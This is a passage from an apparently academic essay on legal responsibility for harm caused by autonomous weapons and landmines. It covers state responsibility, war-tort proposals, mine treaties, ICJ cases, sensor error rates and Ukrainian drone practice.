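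If Sari is right, tight limits make a mistake less likely but do not complete the commander's duty. Either a person must then do the last part of the check or the law must let the machine do it. The ICRC's position is closer to this than it first appears, because it also says that advance instructions are not enough and that attackers must do what they feasibly can to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, goes further and calls for active and constant, or at least frequent, human control over every attack, a standard that thirty unattended days would not meet.

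Critics on the other side worry that the limits will make it seem acceptable to let weapons make a decision that people should make. Article 36 calls measures such as clearing an area of civilians "work-arounds", because the army changes the area to suit a weapon that cannot cope with it. Once an army has declared a zone empty, soldiers may expect anyone found there to prove that they are not a target, although the law puts the burden on the attacker. The farmer who slips past the barrier to save a crop might then be blamed for being on the road. This is not much of a problem for a missile-defence system on a warship, which can operate far from anyone's home. On farmland, clearing the area harms farmers even if it works, since thirty days away from the fields could lose them the harvest.

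## The view that the state should answer, whoever gave the order

Even tight limits on autonomous weapons would leave some deaths for which no officer deserves blame. Some international lawyers would therefore put the main burden on the state that fielded the weapon. The farmer's family would not have to work out whether the commander, a tester or an engineer made the decisive mistake, and the state would pay any compensation. SIPRI (2022) treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as the two central legal routes, and notes that there has been little policy debate about how either would work in practice.

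### Whose act the strike is

The UN's International Law Commission completed the basic rules of state responsibility in 2001. Courts and governments regularly cite them as customary law, though they are not a treaty. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, to the state. Zigane (2026) argues in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that the use of AI does not change these conditions. Soldiers armed the road weapons while on duty, so the strike on the tractor is attributable to their state, whatever the commander foresaw.

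Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, calls the attribution of an autonomous weapon's conduct to the state "unquestionable", even when the weapon hits something its user never intended. Otherwise, she warns, it might become impossible to establish that a state had broken the rules on attacks. A few scholars doubt that a machine's conduct can be attributed to a state that did not directly control it. Gaeta's view seems right, because a minefield is the work of the army that laid it even though a pressure plate fires each mine.

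*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for autonomous cyber weapons by focusing on authorisation. Someone approves a cyber weapon well before it does any damage, and can later claim not to have known what it would do. The paper therefore bases the state's responsibility on the decision to authorise, which it attributes to the state under Article 4. It criticises writers who rely on Article 8, which covers people outside the state's organs whom the state instructs, directs or controls. Article 8 imposes a demanding test of control that is unnecessary for a state's own cyber command. The same reasoning applies to soldiers who arm weapons beside a road.

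Holding the state responsible does not help much if an armed group laid the weapons, because the family would then usually have to show that the group acted under a state's control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) requires "effective control" of the operation in which the violation occurred. Zigane prefers the looser test of "overall control", which the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal used, because opaque software makes it hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. But the ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007.

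A state can also be at fault before anyone deploys the weapon. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* counts among such faults a failure to ensure that a system complies with the law when the state develops or acquires it. If the ministry bought the road weapons without checking how they responded to farm vehicles, that failure might itself be a breach. The family could then rely on mistakes by the designer and the reviewer as well as the commander, without dividing the blame among them.

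### Proving a breach

Attribution only establishes whose act it was. The family must still show that the act was unlawful, which is harder than supporters of the view sometimes suggest.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, gives the example of villagers who flee an attack at night and approach a base guarded by an automatic weapon, carrying machetes for protection. The system flags them as a threat, they do not heed the warnings, and human sentries wrongly confirm that they are hostile. The commander authorises fire. The killings are clearly the state's act, but lawyers disagree about whether they breach the rule of distinction. Some think it is enough that the people attacked were civilians. Others think that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach. Pacholska finds modest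 support for the second reading in practice. She concludes that the real gap in responsibility comes from old uncertainties in the law of war rather than from AI.

On that reading, if the commander took every feasible precaution on day one, the state may owe the farmer's family nothing. To show otherwise, the family would need much of the same evidence as in a case against the commander, such as test reports, harvest dates and what intelligence officers knew about the road. They would not have to prove a guilty mind, but might still have to prove what a careful attacker could have known.

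Beard (2014), in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, is more pessimistic. He argues that the "elusive search for individual culpability" foreshadows fundamental problems in holding states responsible too. He sees human judgement as the central legal requirement, especially under the rules that protect civilians. If nobody judged whether firing on the tractor was lawful, suing the state does not supply that judgement. A court could still assess the order given on day one, so this objection is weaker for a weapon left active for an hour than for one left alone for a month.

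### Crootof's war torts

In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposes a way to reduce what victims must prove. She imagines a torpedo-armed vessel that patrols a set area and sinks a cruise ship. She argues that if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, nobody has committed a war crime. She does not want to extend war crimes to carelessness because she thinks this would be unjust and would weaken international criminal law. She turns instead to tort, the part of domestic law under which people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. Courts and legislatures reshaped tort law during the Industrial Revolution, when machines began to injure people whom nobody had meant to harm.

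Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of war that gives rise to state responsibility. The same act can also be a war crime. Attribution would need no new law, but Crootof would add strict liability for autonomous weapons, so that a state would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. She argues first that it will be nearly impossible to trace an accident to one person's carelessness in designing, building or using such a weapon. She also points out that under a negligence rule, an army could meet the standard of care and leave the victims with the loss. Strict liability gives the army a reason to consider how often it uses the weapon, as well as how carefully. If the ministry had to pay for every tractor the weapon hit, a commander might decide that leaving it on a farm road for thirty days was not worth the cost.

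She would allow the state one defence, that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk, and the state would have to prove it. This defence could apply if the farmer had climbed over a barrier to reach the field.

The 2016 proposal still requires a serious violation, so if an honest mistake is not a violation, strict liability may not help the family at all. In a later article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) extends the idea to lawful acts, so that states would have to pay for civilian harm whether or not they had broken the law. This would cover the farmer, but also civilians killed by ordinary bombs and shells in lawful attacks. The wider coverage makes the proposal fairer to victims but much harder to get states to accept.

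The earlier version also treats mines oddly. Crootof distinguishes autonomous weapons from landmines, which only react to preset triggers, and suggests that a negligence standard may suit a non-autonomous weapon that malfunctions. The family might then have to prove carelessness if a pressure mine killed the farmer, but not if a munition with a camera did. Her reason is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, but someone who lays a mine cannot predict who will drive over it either. If the argument for strict liability is that an army left something dangerous where civilians may go, it applies to both weapons.

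### What mine law offers as a model

Mine law already imposes some duties without requiring anyone to find a guilty officer. Amended Protocol II makes a party responsible for every mine it employed. But this responsibility is "in accordance with the provisions of this Protocol", which require the party to look after its mines but give the people injured by them no right to compensation.

States went a little further in 2003 with the CCW's Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war. It covers shells, bombs and other munitions that were abandoned or failed to explode, but not mines, which already had their own protocol. Whoever controls the territory must clear them. If the party that used them no longer controls the ground, it must help after the fighting, "where feasible", with technical, financial, material or human resources. Amended Protocol II requires only technical and material assistance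 from a party that laid mines on ground it no longer controls. The duty in Protocol V applies whether or not the munitions were used lawfully, so it resembles liability without fault, though only for the cost of clearance. It might apply to an autonomous munition that crashed without exploding, if the munition did not count as a mine.

Article 6 of the Mine Ban Treaty requires each member "in a position to do so" to provide assistance for the care, rehabilitation, and social and economic reintegration of people injured by mines. A survivor does not have to win a lawsuit or prove who laid the mine. But the duty falls on members in general and is no heavier for the state that laid the mine. In practice, survivors depend mostly on their own governments, foreign donors and charities. The United States was for many years the largest national donor to mine clearance, although it never joined the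 treaty.

So the state or group that caused the harm often pays little, and an invaded country such as Croatia may have to pay instead. The difficulty of sending engineers into enemy territory is a weaker excuse when weapons can report their position and shut down on command. A new treaty could require the party that deployed such weapons to disable them remotely and hand over their locations, even after it had lost the territory.

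Iraq is an exception. After it invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council declared it liable for all direct loss and damage from the invasion. A UN commission paid claimants about $52 billion, mostly from Iraqi oil revenue, and finished in 2022. The payments covered harm from mines that Iraqi forces had left behind. Claimants did not have to show that anyone had laid a particular mine unlawfully, because Iraq's liability came from the invasion itself. This is close to what Crootof wants, but it required a defeated state, a united Security Council and a source of money that others could control.

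### Mines before international tribunals

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck moored mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. British minesweepers later found 22 German-type mines there. Britain could not prove who had laid them, though it suspected that Yugoslavia had, with Albania's help. In 1949 the ICJ nevertheless held Albania responsible. The judges found that Albania had watched the channel so closely that nobody could have mined it without its knowledge, and that it had not warned the approaching ships. The court set compensation at £843,947. Albania did not pay, and the two governments settled only in 1992, when Albania agreed to pay $2 million as part of a deal that also released Albanian gold held since the Second World War.

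The judges accepted indirect evidence of Albania's knowledge, partly because a victim can rarely gather direct proof on another state's territory, but they did not infer that knowledge merely from Albania's control of the waters. The farmer's family could make a similar argument for indirect evidence if the army held the weapon's logs and refused to release them. But the court still had to decide what Albania knew, so attribution does not always remove the need to establish a state's knowledge.

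In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the ICJ found in 1986 that the US president had authorised a government agency to mine Nicaraguan ports, and that people paid or instructed by that agency had laid mines in or near three of them in early 1984. Explosions damaged ships from several countries. The court held that the mining was an unlawful use of force, and that the United States had also broken the law by failing to warn shipping. Although the president had authorised the mining, the judgment bound the state and imposed nothing on him personally.

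The court did not, however, attribute the Contra rebels' violations to the United States. As Malik and colleagues note, even financing, organising and equipping the rebels, selecting their targets and planning their operations was not enough. The mining was easier to attribute because the people who laid the mines were working under American instructions. The court ordered reparation but never fixed an amount. The United States had withdrawn from the proceedings and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991 without having received any payment under the judgment.

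The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries created by treaty in 2000, ruled on claims about land mines. Both armies had laid mines extensively during their war of 1998 to 2000, many of them to protect trenches. The commission held that the newer mine treaties did not yet reflect customary law, but that parts of the 1980 protocol did, including its rules on recording minefields and its ban on indiscriminate use. The claims about mines still largely failed, because the commission required clear and convincing evidence. In 2009 it awarded Ethiopia about $174 million and Eritrea about $164 million, mainly for other violations and, in Ethiopia's case, for Eritrea's unlawful resort to force. Neither government is known to have paid the other.

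These cases give the state view mixed support. Judges held Albania and the United States responsible without convicting anyone, and Albania lost even though nobody could prove who had laid the mines. But both states were at fault partly for failing to warn ships, which is much easier to prove than a misjudgement about civilian traffic on a road. The dispute most like the farmer's concerned mines on land where two armies had fought, and there was usually too little evidence to hold either state responsible.

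### Getting a state into court

Only states can bring cases before the ICJ, and only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction. By Crootof's count, 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted that jurisdiction as generally compulsory by 2016. China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. The farmer's government might also decline to sue a powerful ally, and if the government's own army had laid the weapons, there might be no other state willing to take up the case.

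Any state may in principle invoke responsibility for breaches of the basic rules of the law of war, because those rules protect the international community as a whole. Zigane says that states not directly injured may also take lawful measures, such as suspending arms transfers, to stop these breaches. But she finds them reluctant to do so when alliances and arms sales are at stake.

Victims often cannot sue a state in domestic courts either. In 2012 the ICJ ruled that Italian courts had to respect Germany's immunity even for crimes its forces committed in the Second World War. The United States has paid some foreign claims under a 1942 statute, but the statute excludes harm from combat. Crootof proposes a treaty requiring states to create liability in their own courts, which could mean waiving immunity. She also suggests a special tribunal where independent representatives could sue on behalf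 of victims. She admits that states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage but brought few into force.

Human rights courts offer some people a better route. In *Albekov and Others v. Russia* (2008), relatives of villagers killed in a mined area of Chechnya brought a case against their own state at the European Court of Human Rights. The parties disputed who had laid the mines, but the court did not need to decide. It found that Russia had violated the right to life because it knew about the mines and had failed to clear or mark them or to warn residents properly. But the court has also held that a state generally lacks jurisdiction over people caught up in active fighting between armies abroad, and Russia left the court's system in 2022.

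### Money, blame and the commander

Victims may want more than compensation. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that punishment gives them the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned and helps to avoid collective blame. The concern about collective blame counts against state liability in particular, because taxpayers who had no say in the road deployment would pay for it, while the officer who ordered it might pay nothing.

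Crootof thinks separating payment from guilt is an advantage. Her main example is Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the USS *Vincennes* mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised it to fire despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. All 290 people on board died. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families but never admitted fault. Crootof concludes that states may resist moral blame more than paying compensation, and would accept liability more readily if it did not label them criminals.

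That may be good politics, but the example also supports Human Rights Watch's position. The families received money eight years later, without an admission, and the navy never publicly punished anyone. State responsibility can work differently. Under the 2001 articles, reparation can include acknowledging the breach or formally apologizing, and a judgment can itself condemn a state. A treaty on war torts could require a public finding of what went wrong before the state paid, though this would remove the feature that attracted some governments to the scheme.

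Legally, a state's payment does not protect its officers. Pacholska treats state and individual responsibility as complementary, and Crootof would still prosecute people who used autonomous weapons recklessly or to commit war crimes. In practice, though, if the family can win without showing who was careless, nobody may bother to find out, and a ministry can treat the matter as closed once it has paid. But a state that has to pay repeatedly has a reason to discipline careless commanders and return faulty weapons to their makers. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the state has to pay. Crootof cites a report that the United States paid civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan about $32 million between 2001 and early 2007, a tiny fraction of what those wars cost.

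Malik and colleagues recognise that attributing the authorisation to the state settles its responsibility towards other states but does not require it to show the decision to anyone at home. They propose that, within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for offensive use that might affect civilian infrastructure, a government notify a legislative committee cleared to see classified information. The notice would confirm that officials had identified who authorised the weapon and assessed proportionality, and would describe the targets and the foreseeable collateral effects.

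They examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found at most one that could lawfully receive such a notice today, the pair of US congressional intelligence committees, and only for covert action, not ordinary military operations. In several countries, the laws that give these bodies access to secrets also keep them away from operations in progress. They suggest amending those laws so that a minister could postpone the committee's review during an operation, but would have to give reasons and allow the review afterwards. For the farmer's road, such a notice would record what the army expected before the tractor arrived, and an outside body would have a copy when the family asked why the weapons were there.

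## Can the authoriser know what the weapon will strike?

A record of what the army expected is useful only if the army could form a sensible expectation. On day one, the commander on the farmer's road could not know that a tractor would come past on day twenty. Those who would hold the authoriser responsible say the commander could still find out what sort of traffic used the road. The ICRC thinks such knowledge is enough only within strict limits, and Sparrow thinks a sufficiently autonomous weapon would make even this general knowledge impossible. Mine law partly avoided the problem because its rules concerned the mined ground rather than the vehicles that might cross it.

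### The ground as the target

Article 3(8) of the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) prohibits the indiscriminate use of mines. It defines this as "any placement" that meets one of three conditions, and the 1980 protocol, in the ICRC's treaty database, already used the word "placement". Placement is indiscriminate if the mines are not on, or directed against, a military objective, if their delivery method cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or if the person laying them could expect excessive civilian harm. An investigator therefore has to judge what that person did and expected when laying the mines, and the later explosion matters mainly as evidence of that.

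If the military objective had to be a vehicle, the person laying the mine could hardly ever meet this standard, because the vehicle would not have arrived yet. Treating the land itself as the objective avoids this problem. According to the United Nations record, the United States delegate said on the day the conference adopted the protocol that an area of land could be a legitimate military objective for landmines, provided that neutralising or denying it offered a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Several NATO members said much the same about attacks in general when they joined Additional Protocol I, and the ICRC gives a hill as an example of something that can become a military objective.

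On this reading, the target is a place that the commander can inspect. If enemy tanks have to use a certain mountain pass, the commander can use a map and a patrol to find out whether closing it would help, and the pass will still be there twenty days later. A civilian who dies there is not the target of the attack, so the death counts as incidental harm.

Armies lay mines largely to keep the enemy off a piece of ground, and a minefield the enemy knows about can do that without any mine exploding. The protocol even counts "phoney" minefields, which contain no mines, as minefields. But even when a road is a military objective, the rule against excessive harm requires the commander to estimate how many civilians will use it and the military value of closing it.

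This reasoning fits a roaming weapon badly. Article 3(8) does not cover an armed drone in flight, because nobody has placed it on the ground to wait for a passer-by. The nearest equivalent to placement is activation, but the launch point is a poor guide to what the drone will hit. The authoriser would have to treat the whole search area as the objective. A roadside mine that reaches 60 metres covers at most about one hectare, whereas a drone with a three-kilometre search radius covers about 2,800 hectares. Few commanders could honestly say that denying the enemy every farm and lane in an area that large offered a definite military advantage. For mines, Article 3(9) already forbids treating several clearly separate objectives in a village or town as one.

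Armies also use drones to keep vehicles off a particular road, which is more like using a minefield. But soldiers can fence a minefield and warn people where it ends. A drone that can follow something across the fields has no such boundary unless its designers or operators set one.

The ICRC's proposed limits would also rule out the American approach for autonomous weapons. The ICRC would permit only targets that are military by nature, and land is a military objective only by location. The ICRC's test concerns what will trigger the strike, while the American statement concerns the place that the weapon denies to the enemy. The two approaches lead to much the same result for a mine in an empty pass, but not for one on the farmer's road, because the road may be worth closing even though most of the vehicles on it are civilian.

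### Whether a mine selects anything

Frank Sauer, who with Rosert advised campaigners not to copy the mine campaign, argues in *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024) that a tripwire mine has no autonomy in choosing or attacking targets, because it is only ever off or on. The ICRC calls the same mine a rudimentary autonomous weapon, because it detects a person and explodes without anyone intervening.

If Sauer is right, the only selection was the layer's choice of where to put the mine, and it is easy to see why the layer's side should answer for it. But we could then learn little from the mine treaties about weapons that do select targets. Someone who accepts Sparrow's argument could say that mine law was able to assign responsibility because mines choose nothing. If the ICRC is right, states have since 1907 been assigning responsibility for weapons that select targets, which is a helpful precedent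 for those who would hold the authoriser responsible. The precedent also helps the ICRC, because states put special limits on these weapons and did not rely on the layer's judgement alone.

Sauer's distinction is hard to maintain, because he accepts that some anti-tank mines select targets, if crudely. His main example fires when something presses hard enough on a cable. A tripwire also needs a minimum pull, so the cable differs only in that fewer things set it off. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports that three speakers at an expert meeting in Switzerland agreed that no clear line separates automated weapons from autonomous ones. Some participants objected that a definition covering weapons already in service was too broad to use for regulation.

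The label matters less to the authoriser than being able to list what will set the weapon off and how often each of those things comes past. A very simple weapon can make this easy. An officer who orders a tripwire across a footpath knows that it will kill whoever walks into it. Laying one near a village is harder to excuse because the officer can foresee the result almost perfectly.

### Vehicle mines that people can set off

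A mine's name does not reliably indicate what will trigger it. Someone on foot will usually not trigger a pressure fuze set for vehicles, but some anti-vehicle mines have a tilt rod instead, which a person pushing through tall crops can set off. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have never fully agreed whether an anti-vehicle mine with such a sensitive fuze counts as a banned anti-personnel mine.

Anti-handling devices cause a similar problem. A vehicle mine with one may kill a farmer who tries to drag it off a track, even though a person's weight would never set off its pressure plate. In its 1996 statement, Germany relied on the word "primarily" in the protocol's definition to keep vehicle mines with these devices out of the anti-personnel category. The Mine Ban Treaty does not ban a vehicle mine for having an anti-handling device, although Sauer writes that it permits only vehicle mines without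 one.

These categories depend on what the designer intended. That is reasonable for deciding which mines to ban, but a commander told only that a mine is "anti-vehicle" does not know enough to judge the danger to people working in the fields.

### The German PARM

Sauer's example is the PARM, a German mine from the 1980s that stands beside the road and fires an anti-tank warhead sideways. A thin fibre-optic cable runs across the road, and pressure on it changes how much light gets through. A car can cross safely, but a tank squeezes the cable hard enough to fire the warhead. Tracked vehicles also tend to break the cable, which fires the warhead too. Sauer points out that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might press hard enough at one point to set the mine off. A commander could know about this weakness in advance without knowing which truck would pick up a pebble.

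The weapon is still being bought. Germany ordered 2,600 in November 2023, with an option for 10,000 more, according to Army Technology.

Sauer then imagines a version with AI that would fire only if an object pressed on the cable like a Russian T-72 tank and also looked, sounded and gave off heat like one. Requiring several sensors to agree can greatly reduce mistaken strikes. Suppose each of four checks wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in ten. If the errors are unrelated, only one in 10,000 will pass all four. The mine will also fire at fewer tanks, only about 81 per cent of them if each check recognises 95 per cent. But the errors may be related. A large bulldozer is heavy, hot and loud, and runs on tracks, so if it passes one check, it is more likely to pass the others.

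Sauer thinks this mine would be easier to justify than the old one, because its operator could better foresee what it would hit and could switch it off by radio. In his view, an operator who can foresee the results and retake control can be held responsible for them. He leaves open how reliable the mine would have to be, asking whether one false alarm in a million would be safe enough, or only one in ten million. He also worries that an enemy could trick a camera-only mine into firing at a minivan, and suggests that designers might keep the cable as a safeguard.

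Valpolini (2024), in *Eurosatory 2024*, reports that the manufacturer, TDW, has replaced the cable with a new sensor package in the real successor, the PARM NextGen. Vibration and acoustic sensors, which use little power, switch on an infrared sensor when something approaches. TDW says this discriminates between targets better than the cable did. But the first two sensors seem to be there mainly to save the battery, so the three may not be the independent checks that Sauer imagined. A commander would need to see the test results, including those for tractors, before relying on TDW's claim.

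The radio control may protect the farmer better than the new sensors do. Soldiers can arm the mine and make it safe as often as they like from several hundred metres away. TDW describes this as a way to let friendly vehicles through, but a soldier who can see the road could also let a tractor through. If no soldier is watching, the commander relies on the infrared sensor for as long as the battery lasts, which is up to 30 days.

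### Russia's POM-3

Better sensors do not always help with distinction. The POM-3 is a Russian anti-personnel mine that came to light in Ukraine in March 2022. According to *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine* (F. and Jenzen-Jones, 2022), rockets scatter it from 5 to 15 kilometres away, and it pushes a seismic sensor into the ground on landing. The mine compares vibrations with stored signatures and fires if they resemble human footsteps closely enough and are getting stronger, which suggests that someone is approaching. A charge throws the warhead to about waist height, where it bursts into some 1,850 fragments.

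Reports at the time repeated a claim that the mine could distinguish soldiers from civilians. F. and Jenzen-Jones judge this implausible, given what is publicly known about its sensors. *AI expert dismisses Russian weapons' claim as bogus* (Griffith, 2022) quotes Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI who campaigns against autonomous weapons, making a similar judgement. Walsh thought that the mine might be able to tell an adult from a child, whose steps shake the ground less, but that an adult further away would produce much the same signal as a nearby child. The arms director of Human Rights Watch (2022) also said that such mines do not distinguish combatants from civilians.

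The POM-3 is much more selective than a pressure plate, but the footsteps it detects are almost no help in telling a soldier from a civilian. A tank's shape is better evidence of a lawful target, because civilians hardly ever drive tanks. An authoriser therefore needs a sensor that measures something closely tied to being a lawful target, and a more complicated sensor may not do that.

The officer who orders the POM-3 into use can still predict that people on foot will set it off. One launcher can scatter an estimated 600 of these mines in a full salvo, onto ground that its crew cannot see. If civilians walking there set one off, the officer cannot blame an unpredictable machine, because the mine worked as designed.

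### Sensor-fused munitions

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions dealt with weapons that choose an object within a small area. It bans munitions that scatter explosive submunitions, but exempts those that meet five conditions:

- the munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
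- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions that scan the ground for vehicles as they fall and fire downwards at what they detect. The ICRC notes that the conditions are meant to avoid "indiscriminate area effects", and they do limit how much can go wrong, since two submunitions can strike at most two wrong vehicles.

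The conditions do not set a maximum error rate, however, and they do not require the "target object" to be military. The gunner's knowledge of what the shell will hit comes mostly from an observer, who has often just seen armoured vehicles there, and from the short search, which the submunitions finish within a minute. If the gunner fired the same shell at a village road without anyone looking first, it would still meet all five conditions, but the gunner would know much less about what it would hit.

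### A thousand civilian vehicles and ten military ones

What a sensor-triggered weapon strikes depends heavily on the traffic that passes it. Suppose that 1,000 civilian and 10 military vehicles drive past a field of these weapons, which fire at 90 per cent of the military vehicles and, by mistake, at 1 per cent of the civilian ones. If the munitions last and the traffic keeps coming, the weapons would strike about 10 civilian and 9 military vehicles. The manufacturer could truthfully say that the weapons leave 99 per cent of civilian vehicles alone, yet more than half of the strikes would hit civilian vehicles.

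The expected number of strikes on civilian vehicles is their number multiplied by the false-alarm rate, and the expected number of strikes on military vehicles is their number multiplied by the detection rate. In the table, one figure changes at a time and the detection rate stays at 90 per cent.

| Civilian vehicles | Military vehicles | False-alarm rate | Civilian vehicles struck | Military vehicles struck | Civilian share of strikes |
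|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 92% |

Reducing civilian traffic to a tenth, which a roadblock might do in an afternoon, protects civilians exactly as much as making the sensor ten times better. In the last row, only one military vehicle comes instead of ten. The civilian harm is the same, but the army gets very little for it, so the commander also needs good intelligence about the enemy.

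An error rate is not much use to an authoriser who does not know how much civilian traffic to expect. If 1,000 civilian vehicles passed, weapons that met Sauer's standard of one false alarm in a million would have about a one in 1,000 chance of striking any of them. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the weapons would almost certainly strike at least one.

Published error rates can also be ambiguous. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that warns of drones and missiles. Suppose a manufacturer quoted the same figure for the road weapons. If it meant that they fired at 1.6 per cent of civilian vehicles, they would strike about 16 civilian vehicles in the first case in the table. If it meant that 1.6 per cent of all strikes were mistakes, they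 would probably strike none. A commander who did not ask which was meant could misjudge the expected number of civilian vehicles struck by a factor of about a hundred.

The calculation also treats errors as equally likely for every vehicle, which they may not be. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent might mean that the software misreads one kind of vehicle nearly every time and the rest hardly ever. If it misread the farmer's tractor and high-sided trailer in this way, the farmer would be in great danger on every trip. The commander would need to know which vehicles the testers had used, as well as the average result.

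The error rate may not hold in a new place either. One speaker at the 2016 meeting said that every autonomous system has a model of the environment it can operate in, and its behaviour becomes unpredictable outside that environment. An error rate measured in a desert may be badly wrong for farmland at harvest time. Sparrow's learning machine would make this problem worse, because its learning could change the error rate after the commander had relied on it.

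Air defence avoids much of this difficulty. Another speaker described the American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian aircraft and uses them to set the zones in which it will fire. The speaker knew of no reported incident of collateral damage in the previous 11 years. On a country road, an army would have to count the traffic itself, because farmers do not report their tractors' routes the way airlines report their flights to air traffic controllers.

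In the first case in the table, a commander who had done the counting could foresee that the weapons would strike about ten civilian vehicles, though not which ten. Supporters of the authoriser's responsibility can reasonably say that this is enough to judge the order, since a gunner who shells a crossroads also knows only the odds. A commander who expected ten civilian strikes could not claim to be surprised that the tractor was hit. The ICRC would go further and call the activation itself an indiscriminate attack. In Sari's view, even excellent odds would not fulfil the duty to verify the particular vehicle.

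The odds are less helpful when the risk is low. If the soldiers had closed the road and the commander had good reason to expect one civilian strike in a thousand such deployments, the weapon could still strike the farmer. The commander would have known about the risk and accepted it, and could explain why. Whether that deserves blame depends on what the deployment was for and whether a safer weapon was available, and the law sets no threshold below which such a risk is acceptable.

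### Target recognition in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best place to look for real error rates, but the public evidence is limited, and much of the software used at the front performs a simpler task than choosing a target. The Institute for the Study of War describes machine vision as software that lets a drone store the image of a target and follow it as it moves. In May 2026, UNITED24 Media reported that Ukrainian drones were using such software to follow vehicles or people over the last several hundred metres. CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures measure how often a drone hits what it is aimed at, but they don't measure how often it would pick a civilian vehicle if it chose the target itself.

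CSIS reports that recognition software works well in controlled conditions but less well in combat. Decoys, camouflage, fog, snow and dense towns make it less reliable. Its range in combat has increased from about 300 metres to an average of one kilometre. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, among other things. Recognising civilian cars should help to spare them, but soldiers in Ukraine often drive ordinary cars and vans too, so correctly identifying a car may not show whether it is a lawful target.

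The training data have weaknesses too. Ukraine has collected more than two million hours of combat footage, but much of it comes from cheap analogue cameras, as the researcher Kateryna Bondar explains in DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). She expects software trained on it to tell a tank from a human. Telling a troop carrier from a tractor with a trailer is much harder, and the two armies also use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks. According to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, people on both sides worry that false positives could lead to friendly fire. Neither army appears to have published how often its software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

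Ukraine's practice suggests that it considers who is likely to be near a weapon as well as how accurate the weapon is. The Kyiv Independent reports that there is no chance that Ukraine will let its long-range strike drones select their own targets any time soon, because they spend too much time over Russian cities and civilians. The reason given is where the drones fly, though better software might eventually change the policy.

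Ukrainian forces may already have launched drones without knowing exactly what they would strike. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and attacked without further human input. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he told New Scientist, as Tom's Hardware reported.

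If that is how the crew thought about it, their confidence came more from the place than from the software. They expected the drones to kill whatever was there, which is close to how a mine-layer thinks about a closed piece of ground. That approach is defensible only if everyone there is a lawful target. The crew learned what the drones had hit when human-piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal points out that weapons without a data link may leave no video or operator's log. If the truck had belonged to a farmer, an investigator might have had little evidence beyond the later footage and what the crew had known about the area before the launch.

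## Does a time limit keep responsibility with the authoriser?

A commander who cannot know which vehicle will set off a weapon can at least limit how long the weapon stays active, so that an estimate of the traffic has to hold only for that time. Mine designers do this with timers and with batteries that run down, and states have had rules about it since 1907. If these limits work, the authoriser is responsible only for a few hours or days, which a person can sensibly predict. But a weapon may stay active past its limit, and a civilian may arrive before then.

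### Harmless within an hour

The Hague convention of 1907 requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them, and allows anchored mines to stay live until they break loose. The ICRC describes these as design requirements for when the user has lost control over the mines and their effects.

The rules make most sense as a way to keep mines where somebody expects them to be. A mine drifting at two knots covers less than four kilometres in an hour, so the crew that released it can still work out roughly which ships are at risk. After a week in a steady current, it could be more than 600 kilometres away. An anchored mine stays where the navy charted it until its cable snaps.

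For a drifting mine, the one-hour limit starts when control ends, however long the mine has been in the water. For anchored mines, states promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time", and the convention gives no figure. Once a navy stopped watching these mines, it also had to tell shipping where the danger zone was, as soon as military needs allowed.

### Thirty days, then 120

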